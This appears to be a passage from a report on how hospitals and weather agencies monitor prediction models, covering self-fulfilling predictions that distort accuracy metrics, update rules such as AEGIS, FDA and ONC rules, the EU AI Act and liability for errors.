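Even a hospital that records every outcome can misjudge a model, because doctors act on its predictions. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of a serious complication without further treatment. The prediction prompts doctors to treat all of them, and the treatment halves the risk. About 20 patients would then have the complication instead of 40, so the model would appear to have overestimated the risk.

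complications predicted: 100 × 0.40 = 40

complications that occur: 100 × 0.40 × 0.5 = 20

The hospital can't tell from the outcomes alone whether the model is accurate and the treatment works, or the model is too pessimistic and the treatment is useless. In both cases, these figures would make the model look twice as pessimistic as it should be.

Retraining on these records makes the problem worse, because the new version predicts a 20% risk for such patients. If the hospital raises an alert only above 30%, the alerts stop, doctors no longer treat these patients early, and 40 of the next 100 have the complication. The records then show a 40% risk again, and the next retraining brings the alerts back.

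The AUC can mislead in the same way. If the example also includes another 100 patients, whom the model correctly gives a 10% risk and nobody treats, 10 of them have complications with or without alerts. Alerts reduce complications in the first group from 40 to 20, which lowers the AUC across both groups from 0.70 to 0.60. A hospital that had promised to withdraw the model if its AUC fell below 0.65 would switch off an alert that was preventing 20 complications.

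### A harmful model that looks accurate

Good accuracy figures can also hide harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects and experts advise using it less, the centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour has grown, and it correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours.

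But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients it would help and keeps treating those it doesn't. The following numbers are invented, with 100 patients in each group.

| Policy | Alive at six months, slow-growing tumours | Alive at six months, fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

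Twenty more patients die within six months, and the AUC rises because the difference in survival between the groups has grown. This is a self-fulfilling prediction, since the decision based on the model's forecast of a poor outcome helped cause that outcome.

A calibration check would show a change, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% of them survived. But the original prediction would seem to have been too high. If the developer retrained the model to predict 20%, its calibration and AUC would both look good, and the centre would go on withholding a treatment that works.

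Van Amsterdam and colleagues use a simple setting to work out when a change in AUC is a good or bad sign. There are two kinds of patient, the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. Only one group's treatment changes when the hospital starts using the model, so any change in AUC must come from that group.

| Before the model | With the model | AUC rises | AUC falls |
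|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients with a good outlook | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Treat no one | Treat only patients with a good outlook | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients at high risk | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat no one | Treat only patients at high risk | Harmful | Beneficial |

The cancer centre is in the first row of the table, and the alert that halved complications is in the last. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table for reviewing models that hospitals introduced without proper testing, and advise against relying on it for new ones. The table doesn't strictly apply to most hospitals, because they treated some patients and not others before they had a model.

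They also prove that, in this setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction can't have improved treatment. Either doctors treated everyone as before, or they changed treatment only where it made no difference. A hospital that insists on unchanged calibration in a model meant to guide treatment will therefore rule out any model that improves it. A well-calibrated model could still help a hospital plan its beds or tell a patient what to expect.

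These mathematical results don't show how often hospitals use harmful models of this kind. In the researchers' simulations, harmful models appeared even without extreme treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. Doctors sometimes give patients less treatment because their predicted outcome is poor. Some prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer are partly meant to spare patients treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

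Such a policy can also conceal medical progress. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. This rule excludes people with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. If the technology improves enough to save some of them, the hospital won't see this in its records, because none of them receive ECMO.

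The hospital loses information even if the prediction was correct. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, withdrawing it does not change the outcome, but nobody learns whether the prediction was right.

### Finding out what would have happened without the alert

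A hospital's predictions can change the outcomes used to check them. Weather forecasters avoid this problem because their forecasts don't change a storm. Hospitals need some outcomes that the predictions haven't influenced, or a way to estimate them, and each method has an ethical drawback.

One method is to hide the alerts from doctors for a few weeks each year while the software keeps recording its scores. This is simple, and everyone admitted in those weeks gets the same care. But some patients admitted then may suffer harm that an alert would have prevented. Doctors who have come to expect alerts may also be less watchful than before they had them, so the weeks without alerts don't fully recreate care without the model.

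The hospital could instead keep a permanent group without alerts, such as one ward. This allows continuous comparison, but that ward's patients always miss any benefit from the alerts. The comparison will also be biased if the ward has sicker patients or fewer nurses than the others.

A hospital can fairly compare patients with and without alerts by assigning them to the two groups at random. If alerts halve the risk of a complication, and the hospital showed them for 100 patients with a predicted risk of 40% and hid them for another 100, it would expect 20 complications in the first group and 40 in the second. The result in the second group would show that the model's 40% was correct, and the difference between the groups would show the effect of the alerts. But 20 patients in the second group would have had complications that alerts could have prevented.

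Hiding alerts for ten patients instead of 100 would cause about two complications rather than 20, but the hospital would learn much less. The margin of error around 40% would be about 30 percentage points in either direction, rather than about ten.

Withholding alerts is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether they help, as was the case before the ECG trial in Taiwan. Once a trial has shown that alerts save lives, a hospital needs a stronger reason to withhold them just to monitor the model. It could randomly withhold alerts only for patients near the alert threshold, where the benefit of treatment is most doubtful. That would expose fewer people to harm, but the hospital would learn little about the patients at highest risk.

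Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a cluster-randomised trial, which gives the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others and compares their patients' outcomes. This design stops doctors from applying what they learn from one patient's alert to a patient in the comparison group. But it usually needs more patients, and whether a patient benefits from the alerts depends on who treats them. Developers rarely collect this kind of evidence. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the devices cleared in the United States to registered prospective trials, and only three to studies of outcomes such as death or readmission.

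A hospital that doesn't want to withhold alerts can try to account for the treatment mathematically. If everyone in a group received a treatment that halves the risk and 20% had a complication, the risk without treatment was:

20% / 0.5 = 40%

This method doesn't require withholding alerts from anyone, but it does require knowing how well the treatment works. If treatment cut the risk by only a quarter, a 20% risk with treatment means the untreated risk was 20% / 0.75, or about 27%. The best source for the treatment's effect is a large trial in similar patients. Estimates from ordinary records are reliable only if the records contain every important reason why doctors treated some people and not others. If doctors gave the treatment to patients who looked especially ill, and nobody recorded how they looked, the treatment will seem less effective than it is. This error harms patients, and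 nobody can see it because the information needed to detect it was never recorded.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for cases in which doctors treated a patient despite a predicted poor outcome. This avoids experimenting on patients, but it leaves less data to learn from. These patients were also probably healthier than the prediction suggested, so their outcomes are a poor guide to how other patients would do if treated.

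### What hospitals do

Surveys suggest that many hospitals do some testing before launch but much less monitoring afterwards. *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2025) reports that about a quarter of US hospitals were using authorised AI imaging tools in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring.

More recent figures look better but come from a small group. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* reports on interviews with 27 American healthcare leaders in May and June 2026. Of those whose organisations had bought AI from outside, 92% said they had evaluated it, but only 44% had a dedicated testing environment. Some used "validation" to mean that a tool fitted into the working day, while others meant checking its accuracy, bias and drift over time. Many of the tools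 wrote clinical notes or handled billing, so the 92% doesn't show how many hospitals had tested a risk score on their own patients.

Monitoring is harder when a health system uses many tools. TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management* describes Inova Health in Virginia, which has about 70 AI features in use and adds at least 12 a month. It used to track them in spreadsheets and Word documents. Mount Sinai in New York has more than 100 uses of AI and a dedicated laboratory that tests the riskier ones before launch and monitors them afterwards. Both now use a commercial platform to manage the work, though Mount Sinai's Robbie Freeman says the platform can't yet automate the full process.

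*Academic medical centers grapple with AI governance*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes research that found three approaches to evaluating predictive models at American teaching hospitals. Some hospitals had thorough procedures, others were adapting existing procedures, and at others a single person made the decisions without consistent requirements.

Clinician oversight may be the weakest part of monitoring. In *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, Yesil (2026) summarises a review of 12 studies in which nearly all the projects involved clinicians during development and testing, but none reported a formal way for them to oversee the tool after launch. Yesil doesn't name the review, so readers can't easily check the summary. Yesil also treats a lack of reported oversight as proof that there was none, though a study that ended at launch might not have covered later oversight.

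Independent evidence suggests that published guidance has the same gap. Evans (2026) reviewed 32 frameworks for developing and evaluating decision-support software that learns from data, and found none that suggested involving health professionals in monitoring a product after it reached the market. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) describes the evidence on specific monitoring methods as sparse, so a hospital that wants to improve its monitoring has few tested procedures to copy.

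*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes how a trust in Britain's National Health Service wrote a checklist based on problems it had met while introducing AI, mainly software that detects fractures. Part of the evidence came from a study of cases in which clinicians and the software disagreed. Other hospitals could track such disagreements routinely, because a sudden rise would show up well before enough patients had returned with missed fractures to reveal a problem.

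### Locked products and pre-agreed changes

Most AI medical devices can't adapt on their own when patients or equipment change. Farhad Abtahi of the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden told Newsbeast that most are "locked" after approval, so every improvement requires retraining and validation. Locking protects hospitals from sudden changes in a model, but a fault can remain until the developer has produced, tested and obtained permission for a new version.

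The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets developers seek permission in advance for some changes to a predictor. It first discussed the idea in 2019 and issued final guidance in August 2025, according to Afdideh and colleagues. The developer submits a predetermined change control plan, whose three parts describe the intended changes, how the developer will make and test them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new submission. For example, a plan might allow yearly retraining on new X-rays if sensitivity stays above 85%, but not the predictor's use for another disease.

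Britain may use such plans more widely. A national commission recommended them in September 2026, according to Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026), and the government accepted all 44 of its recommendations in October.

Plans agreed in advance can speed up repairs, but a hospital's own test results may then describe a version it no longer uses. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* advises hospitals to record which version produced each output and to validate the model again after any material update. A hospital could run the new version silently beside the old one for a few weeks to see which patients the update moves across the alert threshold.

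Resubmitting the same hundred stored cases every week could also reveal an unannounced change to the model, because a locked model should return exactly the same scores.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues object that the FDA's principles for these plans seem to focus monitoring on how well a model predicts. A plan that allowed any new version with a high AUC would also allow the radiotherapy model. Developers and hospitals also need to track how treatment changes and what happens to patients.

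### AEGIS and the release of new versions

Under the FDA's guidance, developers decide which figures should block an update. Afdideh and colleagues, also at Karolinska, designed AEGIS to turn those choices into explicit rules. They published a preprint in March 2026, and Newsbeast reports that *npj Digital Medicine* published the study on 13 October.

AEGIS divides the data into three sets. The developer trains each version of the predictor on the first and tests it on the second, which stays fixed and is never used for training. The third contains data from the newest patients. The developer uses it to check the version in use, then adds it to the training data for the next version.

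| Output | What it applies to | When AEGIS gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | New version | Its performance on the fixed set is below a safety floor |
| Clinical review | New version | It is only just above the floor, or too far below the first approved version |
| Conditional approval | New version | The inputs have shifted somewhat, or a fairness or explainability score is too low |
| Approve | New version | It passes every check |
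| Alarm | Version in use | It does badly on the newest patients, or their data have shifted greatly |

The decision is the first of the four whose condition applies. Comparing each candidate with the first approved version prevents a slow decline. If each version were allowed to be one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could lose ten points without any single loss looking serious.

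The alarm is separate because a new version and the one in use can fail at the same time. If AEGIS rejects the new version and also raises the alarm, the hospital has no safe version to install and has reason to doubt the one in use. It would then need its plan for working without the model.

The researchers tried the rules on 11 successive versions of a sepsis model, using records from 20,336 patients. AEGIS approved eight versions, approved one conditionally, sent one to clinical review and rejected the last, whose sensitivity had fallen to 43%, below the minimum of 65%. It also raised two alarms, one of them alongside the rejection. The researchers applied the same structure to software that outlines brain tumours on scans.

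This demonstration of the rules doesn't show that they make patients safer. The sepsis model used data from each patient's whole stay in intensive care, so it was recognising past cases rather than predicting new ones. The researchers describe all their thresholds as illustrative.

Some of those thresholds would need revising before a hospital used them. A version goes to clinical review if its sensitivity is between 65% and 66%. If a tenth of the 4,067 patients in the fixed set had sepsis, the margin of error would be nearly five percentage points either way, so chance could easily move a version's measured sensitivity from one side of that range to the other. For small samples, the researchers recommend confidence intervals instead.

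The rules for shifts in the data also have a gap. In the sepsis example, the drift score is the share of inputs whose distribution has changed significantly. A score from 0.30 to 0.70 limits a new version to conditional approval, and a score above 0.90 triggers the alarm. Under the preprint's step-by-step rules, a score of 0.80 leads to neither response.

A harder problem is that AEGIS adds every new batch of patients to the training data, whatever the decision about the model. If doctors' responses to earlier alerts changed those patients' outcomes, the next version will learn from the altered outcomes. The fixed test set can partly guard against this if its patients were never exposed to the alerts. But the test set also becomes outdated, and after some years a version that suits current patients might fail the test because it does worse on past ones.

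### Weather models that change between seasons

Weather agencies see outcomes sooner, but they have to judge new versions more often. In August 2026, in the middle of the hurricane season, ECMWF added the intensity correction to its AI model's single forecast. The model's poor intensity record from 2025 no longer describes that forecast, and an average for all of 2026 would mix results from before and after the change. DeepMind has also presented a successor, WeatherNext 3, and forecasters can't infer its accuracy from the results of earlier models alone.

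With a fast model, a developer can rebuild part of the record. At one minute per run, rerunning a 50-member ensemble for all 148 of the 48-hour Atlantic cases from 2025 would take about five days on a single chip. The agency could then compare the old and new versions on the same storms.

Such a test is weaker than a season of live forecasts. The developers may have trained the new version on those storms, and even if they didn't, they knew how the old version had failed on them. Where possible, an agency should therefore run both versions side by side on new storms before retiring the old one. If the two versions make nearly the same errors on each storm, the old record is still a fair guide to the new version. If the errors differ, forecasters should judge the new version mainly by its own results, even if there are few.

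A new version of a model also affects any consensus forecast that includes it. If a developer fixes a bias in the model and HCCA keeps correcting for it, the correction introduces a new error. The people who maintain the consensus therefore need to know about an update before it takes effect, so that they can run the new version on past storms and recalculate the model's weight and correction.

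## What the law asks and who answers for errors

A weather agency can start using a new AI model as soon as its own staff are satisfied with it, but a company that wants to sell a diagnostic model to American hospitals may first need permission from the FDA. That requirement depends partly on whether doctors can review the basis for the model's advice.

### Four conditions for avoiding device review

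American law generally treats software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals, provided it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern of repeated measurements such as an ECG trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single blood result or a clinical guideline.
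3. It supports a health professional, rather than a patient, with recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The agency explains how it reads these conditions in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January and corrected slightly on 29 January. This is guidance, so it doesn't bind developers, although the law behind it does. To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends giving the professional four kinds of information:

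- what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients
- which inputs it needs, why they matter and how good the data must be
- a plain description of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, including groups for whom it may work badly
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected values

The professional doesn't have to be able to follow the calculation. A general description of the approach can be enough, even for complex or proprietary software. But the FDA also wants the professional to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient.

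In one of the agency's examples, a program fails only this condition. It reads a woman's medical record, including the report on her latest mammogram but not the image, and lists follow-up options. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics, and doctors have plenty of time to consider its advice. The program is still a device because the developer doesn't adequately disclose which information it uses, whether the training and test data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

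A developer could try to supply those variables with an explanation method, which might help satisfy the FDA even if the explanation weren't faithful to the model. The law firm Covington notes that the guidance doesn't directly address how AI products could meet the conditions. The developer of an opaque model that uses ordinary patient records therefore can't be sure whether the model qualifies.

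These rules allow opaque models. If professionals can't review the basis for a model's recommendations, the model loses the exemption and has to go through device review. The developer must then show that it is safe and effective for its stated use, and can do so without explaining individual predictions. The exemption is thus closer to the Explanation View and device review to the Validation View, though the validation is often limited.

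### A risk score and an image classifier

Suppose one developer sells a readable score that estimates a patient's long-term heart attack risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood marker of heart strain. Another sells a neural network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays.

| Condition | Heart risk score | X-ray classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No images, signals or patterns | Meets it | Fails, because it analyses an image |
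| Medical information | Meets it | Fails, for the same reason |
| Recommendations to a professional | Gives one result, which the FDA tolerates if no other is clinically appropriate | Fails if it gives a specific diagnosis |
| Reviewable basis | Meets it if the developer discloses the inputs, method and validation | Can't regain the exemption this way |

The classifier would still be subject to device review if its developer published the code or built a more readable network. In the FDA's examples, the score becomes a device, even if it stays readable, when it adds genetic data with no established relevance or predicts a heart attack within the next 24 hours.

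A professional who has to act at once has no time to review the basis for a recommendation, so the FDA lists a sepsis alarm as an example of a device. Even a simple weighted sum, like the first Epic Sepsis Model, would fit that example if it served as an urgent alarm.

The agency also argues that urgency increases automation bias. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) objects that the agency cites only a 2004 article from an aerospace institute to support this. The mammogram experiment is better evidence that the bias exists, but it suggests that the bias also occurs outside emergencies, since screening images rarely require a decision within minutes.

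### What the FDA changed in 2026

The previous guidance, from 2022, in effect required exempt software to offer a list of options, even if only one made clinical sense. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington points out that the agency has not changed its interpretation of the law. Developers are therefore relying on the FDA's choice not to enforce the rules, which is less secure than an exemption.

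The 2026 guidance also no longer rules out all risk scores, according to Cooley. It moves the limit on urgent decisions from the third condition to the fourth, but the practical result is the same.

The FDA still doesn't define "time-critical" or explain how to decide that only one recommendation is appropriate. In its examples, the agency tolerates a program that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant, used to plan the operation, but not one that predicts a heart attack within 24 hours. A model that predicts which patients will get worse over the next three days falls between these examples, and its developer may need to ask the agency about it.

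### Disclosure rules for health-record software

Hospitals get many predictors as part of their patient-record software, which has its own federal rules. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies this software, and hospitals need certified products to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments.

From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give users access to 31 facts about the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they covered, including who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its training data, its known risks, and how the developer had validated it and would monitor it. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools.

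ONC is now removing both duties. The new rule, HTI-5, takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. ONC made the change partly because developers had reported that most clinical users did not engage with the disclosures. When it proposed the change, it also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, as Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* notes. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirements, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

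Low use by clinicians is weak evidence that the disclosures were useless. A doctor treating a patient has little reason to read about training data, but the people who choose and test the hospital's software have reason to. For example, they would want to know whether a vendor had validated a sepsis model against billing codes.

Hospitals can still ask for this information. According to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), contracts will probably take over much of what certification used to guarantee. A hospital could make the 31 facts a condition of purchase, along with the right to store scores and publish test results. A large hospital system is more likely to get these terms than a small rural hospital, even though the small hospital has fewer staff to run its own tests of the model.

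Developers who want the FDA exemption still have a reason to disclose inputs, methods and validation. The rules may change again, since the government could propose a successor, HTI-6, before the end of 2026, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs an outside body's approval under device law. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs that approval. The Act does not exempt models that let a doctor review the basis for their output.

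Article 13 requires the provider, usually the developer, to make the system transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances in which it may become unsafe. Where appropriate, they must also describe its performance for particular groups and the input data it needs. They must include information that helps explain an output only where applicable, so the article doesn't require an explanation of every prediction.

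Article 14 covers human oversight. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital could do this and still get worse decisions than the model would make alone, because the right to override a model doesn't ensure that people will override it well.

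The outside body that examines a medical device under medical-device law also checks the AI Act's requirements, so the provider doesn't need two separate approvals and can keep one set of technical documents for both laws. Device law already requires clinical evidence and monitoring after sale. The AI Act adds duties on training data, record-keeping and human oversight.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists separately, such as emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Device law applies in the meantime.

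A system already on the market when the duties begin generally has to meet them only if its design changes significantly. This keeps hospitals from suddenly losing a useful tool, but it gives developers a reason to delay major improvements.

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving AI medical devices to a different part of the Act, so that most of the Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly.

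### Following or rejecting a prediction

Meeting the rules for selling a model doesn't determine who pays if the model contributes to an injury. In an American malpractice case, the patient usually has to show that the clinician was less careful than a reasonable clinician would have been, and that this caused harm. Relying on a prediction that turned out to be wrong doesn't by itself make a clinician negligent or excuse them.

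| | Clinician follows the output | Clinician rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| Correct output | Little risk, unless the treatment departs from usual care and the patient is harmed anyway | The patient's lawyer can argue that the clinician ignored a warning |
| Incorrect output | The question is whether a careful clinician would have noticed the error or checked further | The error itself does no harm, but the clinician still answers for the treatment chosen instead |

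Courts have decided very few cases about learned predictors, so lawyers reason from older ones. One of the most influential is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Most owners didn't supply such radios, but the court decided that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a useful device.

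Courts usually give doctors more protection for following the customs of their profession. An exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which Washington's Supreme Court held eye doctors liable for not giving a woman under 40 a simple glaucoma test, although specialists didn't routinely test people her age. If a predictor clearly improved patients' outcomes at little cost, a patient could argue similarly against a hospital that didn't have it. A trial like the one in Taiwan would support such a claim much better than a high AUC on old records.

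For now, usual care is the legally safer choice for a clinician. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the law encourages doctors to use AI to confirm decisions they would have made anyway. Using AI this way would reduce its value, because a model that predicts better than doctors can help only when it changes what they do.

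### What mock jurors decided

Experiments with members of the public partly support this concern. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which about 2,000 American adults read scenarios where a doctor chose a drug dose and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice did not help the doctor in the same way. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, a medical study protocol, also cites evidence that mock jurors don't judge clinicians more harshly for following AI advice that matches standard care.

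Rejecting a correct AI warning appears to increase a clinician's legal risk. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked participants to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants were more likely to side with the patient when AI had detected the abnormality than when it had also missed it. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong could help the radiologist's defence.

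A court should hear those error rates because it otherwise sees only the case that went badly. Most of the first Epic model's alarms at Michigan Medicine were false, so a doctor who wrongly dismissed one may still have been reasonable. The hospital needs a record of alarms and outcomes for monitoring anyway, and the doctor could use it to show how often the alarms were false.

Mock jurors read short scenarios alone, while real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. Most malpractice claims also end before a verdict. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which facts influence people than of how often doctors would lose in court.

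### The hospital and the developer

Patients may also blame the hospital that chose the model. *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 299 and 602 participants. According to Cambridge's Institute of Metabolic Science, people were more likely to hold the hospital responsible, complain and consider legal action when an injury involved AI than when it involved only a human doctor. These reactions were weaker if the doctor had actively worked with the AI instead of just relying on it.

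This gives hospitals an incentive to make human review visible, even where it doesn't improve decisions. A doctor who checks every output and overrules many correct ones might be blamed less than a hospital that sensibly lets the model handle easy cases. The experiments also measured what people said they would do, and few patients injured in hospital sue.

Surveys suggest that clinicians expect to share responsibility for errors but to keep much of it themselves. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, 38% of respondents held the clinician solely responsible for an injury involving AI, and another 48% included the clinician among those responsible. Nobody blamed the developer alone. In a Romanian survey, *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, where respondents could choose more than one answer, 77% assigned responsibility for a wrong AI-assisted diagnosis to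 the clinician, 50% to the developer and 28% to the institution. These opinions don't show what a court would decide.

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, warns that people often confuse legal liability with the clinician's duty to review an output, the hospital's duty to monitor the model and the vendor's duty to keep it accurate. It describes a project in which responsibility for 12 missed blood clots in the lungs remained unclear. A hospital can assign the practical duties in advance by specifying who reviews alerts, who checks the model's accuracy and how quickly the vendor must report a fault. A contract can also settle who reimburses whom, but it can't take away an injured patient's right to sue.

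In the United States, the kind of FDA review a product received affects whether a patient can sue its developer. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court largely barred state-law claims against makers of devices that had passed the strictest review. Most AI devices are instead cleared as equivalent to an existing product, and their developers can generally still face such claims. But the patient has to prove that the product was defective, which is difficult if nobody can say why it made the prediction.

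The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier for patients to prove that defective software harmed them. It applies to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The developer of an opaque model may therefore have more to prove.

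### Weather agencies and their published errors

Weather forecasting has no equivalent of device review. The NHC didn't need a regulator's approval to bring AI models into its operations in 2025, and the AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include weather forecasting. Private companies can also publish their own forecasts.

But public agencies keep authority over official warnings. In the United States, the law puts the Secretary of Commerce in charge of forecasting the weather and issuing storm warnings, and the National Weather Service does this work. The NHC, part of the service, issues a hurricane watch about 48 hours before it expects dangerous winds at the coast, and a warning about 36 hours before. DeepMind's model may influence where forecasters expect the storm to go, but the forecasters decide whether to issue a warning, and the agency is responsible for that decision.

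The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 also requires the agency to report its results against targets set in advance. Two of the measures are the average errors of the agency's 48-hour Atlantic forecasts. Cangialosi and colleagues give the results for 2025.

| 48-hour Atlantic forecasts | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Track error | 52 nautical miles | 53.4 nautical miles |
| Intensity error | 10 knots | 13.7 knots |

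The NHC missed the first target by 3% and the second by 37%. Cangialosi and colleagues attribute the intensity miss mainly to the large share of forecasts that involved rapid intensification. This is plausible because intensity skill rose slightly that year. Readers therefore need the skill figures as well as the targets.

The targets apply to the official forecast, whichever models the forecasters used. If they follow an AI model and its forecast is wrong, the error counts as theirs. The NHC also publishes the models' errors beside its own, and it reports on individual storms, including those it forecast badly, such as Imelda and Fernand in 2025.

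A hospital could publish similar figures for its sepsis alarm, with yearly targets for the share of cases the alarm catches in time and for false alarms. It would need to keep the definition of sepsis fixed and report how ill its patients were, as the NHC reports how hard the storms were to forecast.

Publishing forecast errors doesn't compensate the people they harm, and suing an American weather agency is difficult. In *Brown v. United States* (1986), the families of fishermen who died in a storm off Massachusetts argued that the forecast was wrong because the government had failed to repair a weather buoy. They won at trial but lost on appeal. Federal law protects the government from claims over decisions that involve policy judgement, and the court held that this protection covered decisions about running the buoy. A family that lost someone in a badly forecast hurricane would probably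 face the same obstacle, whether the forecasters used equations or an AI model.
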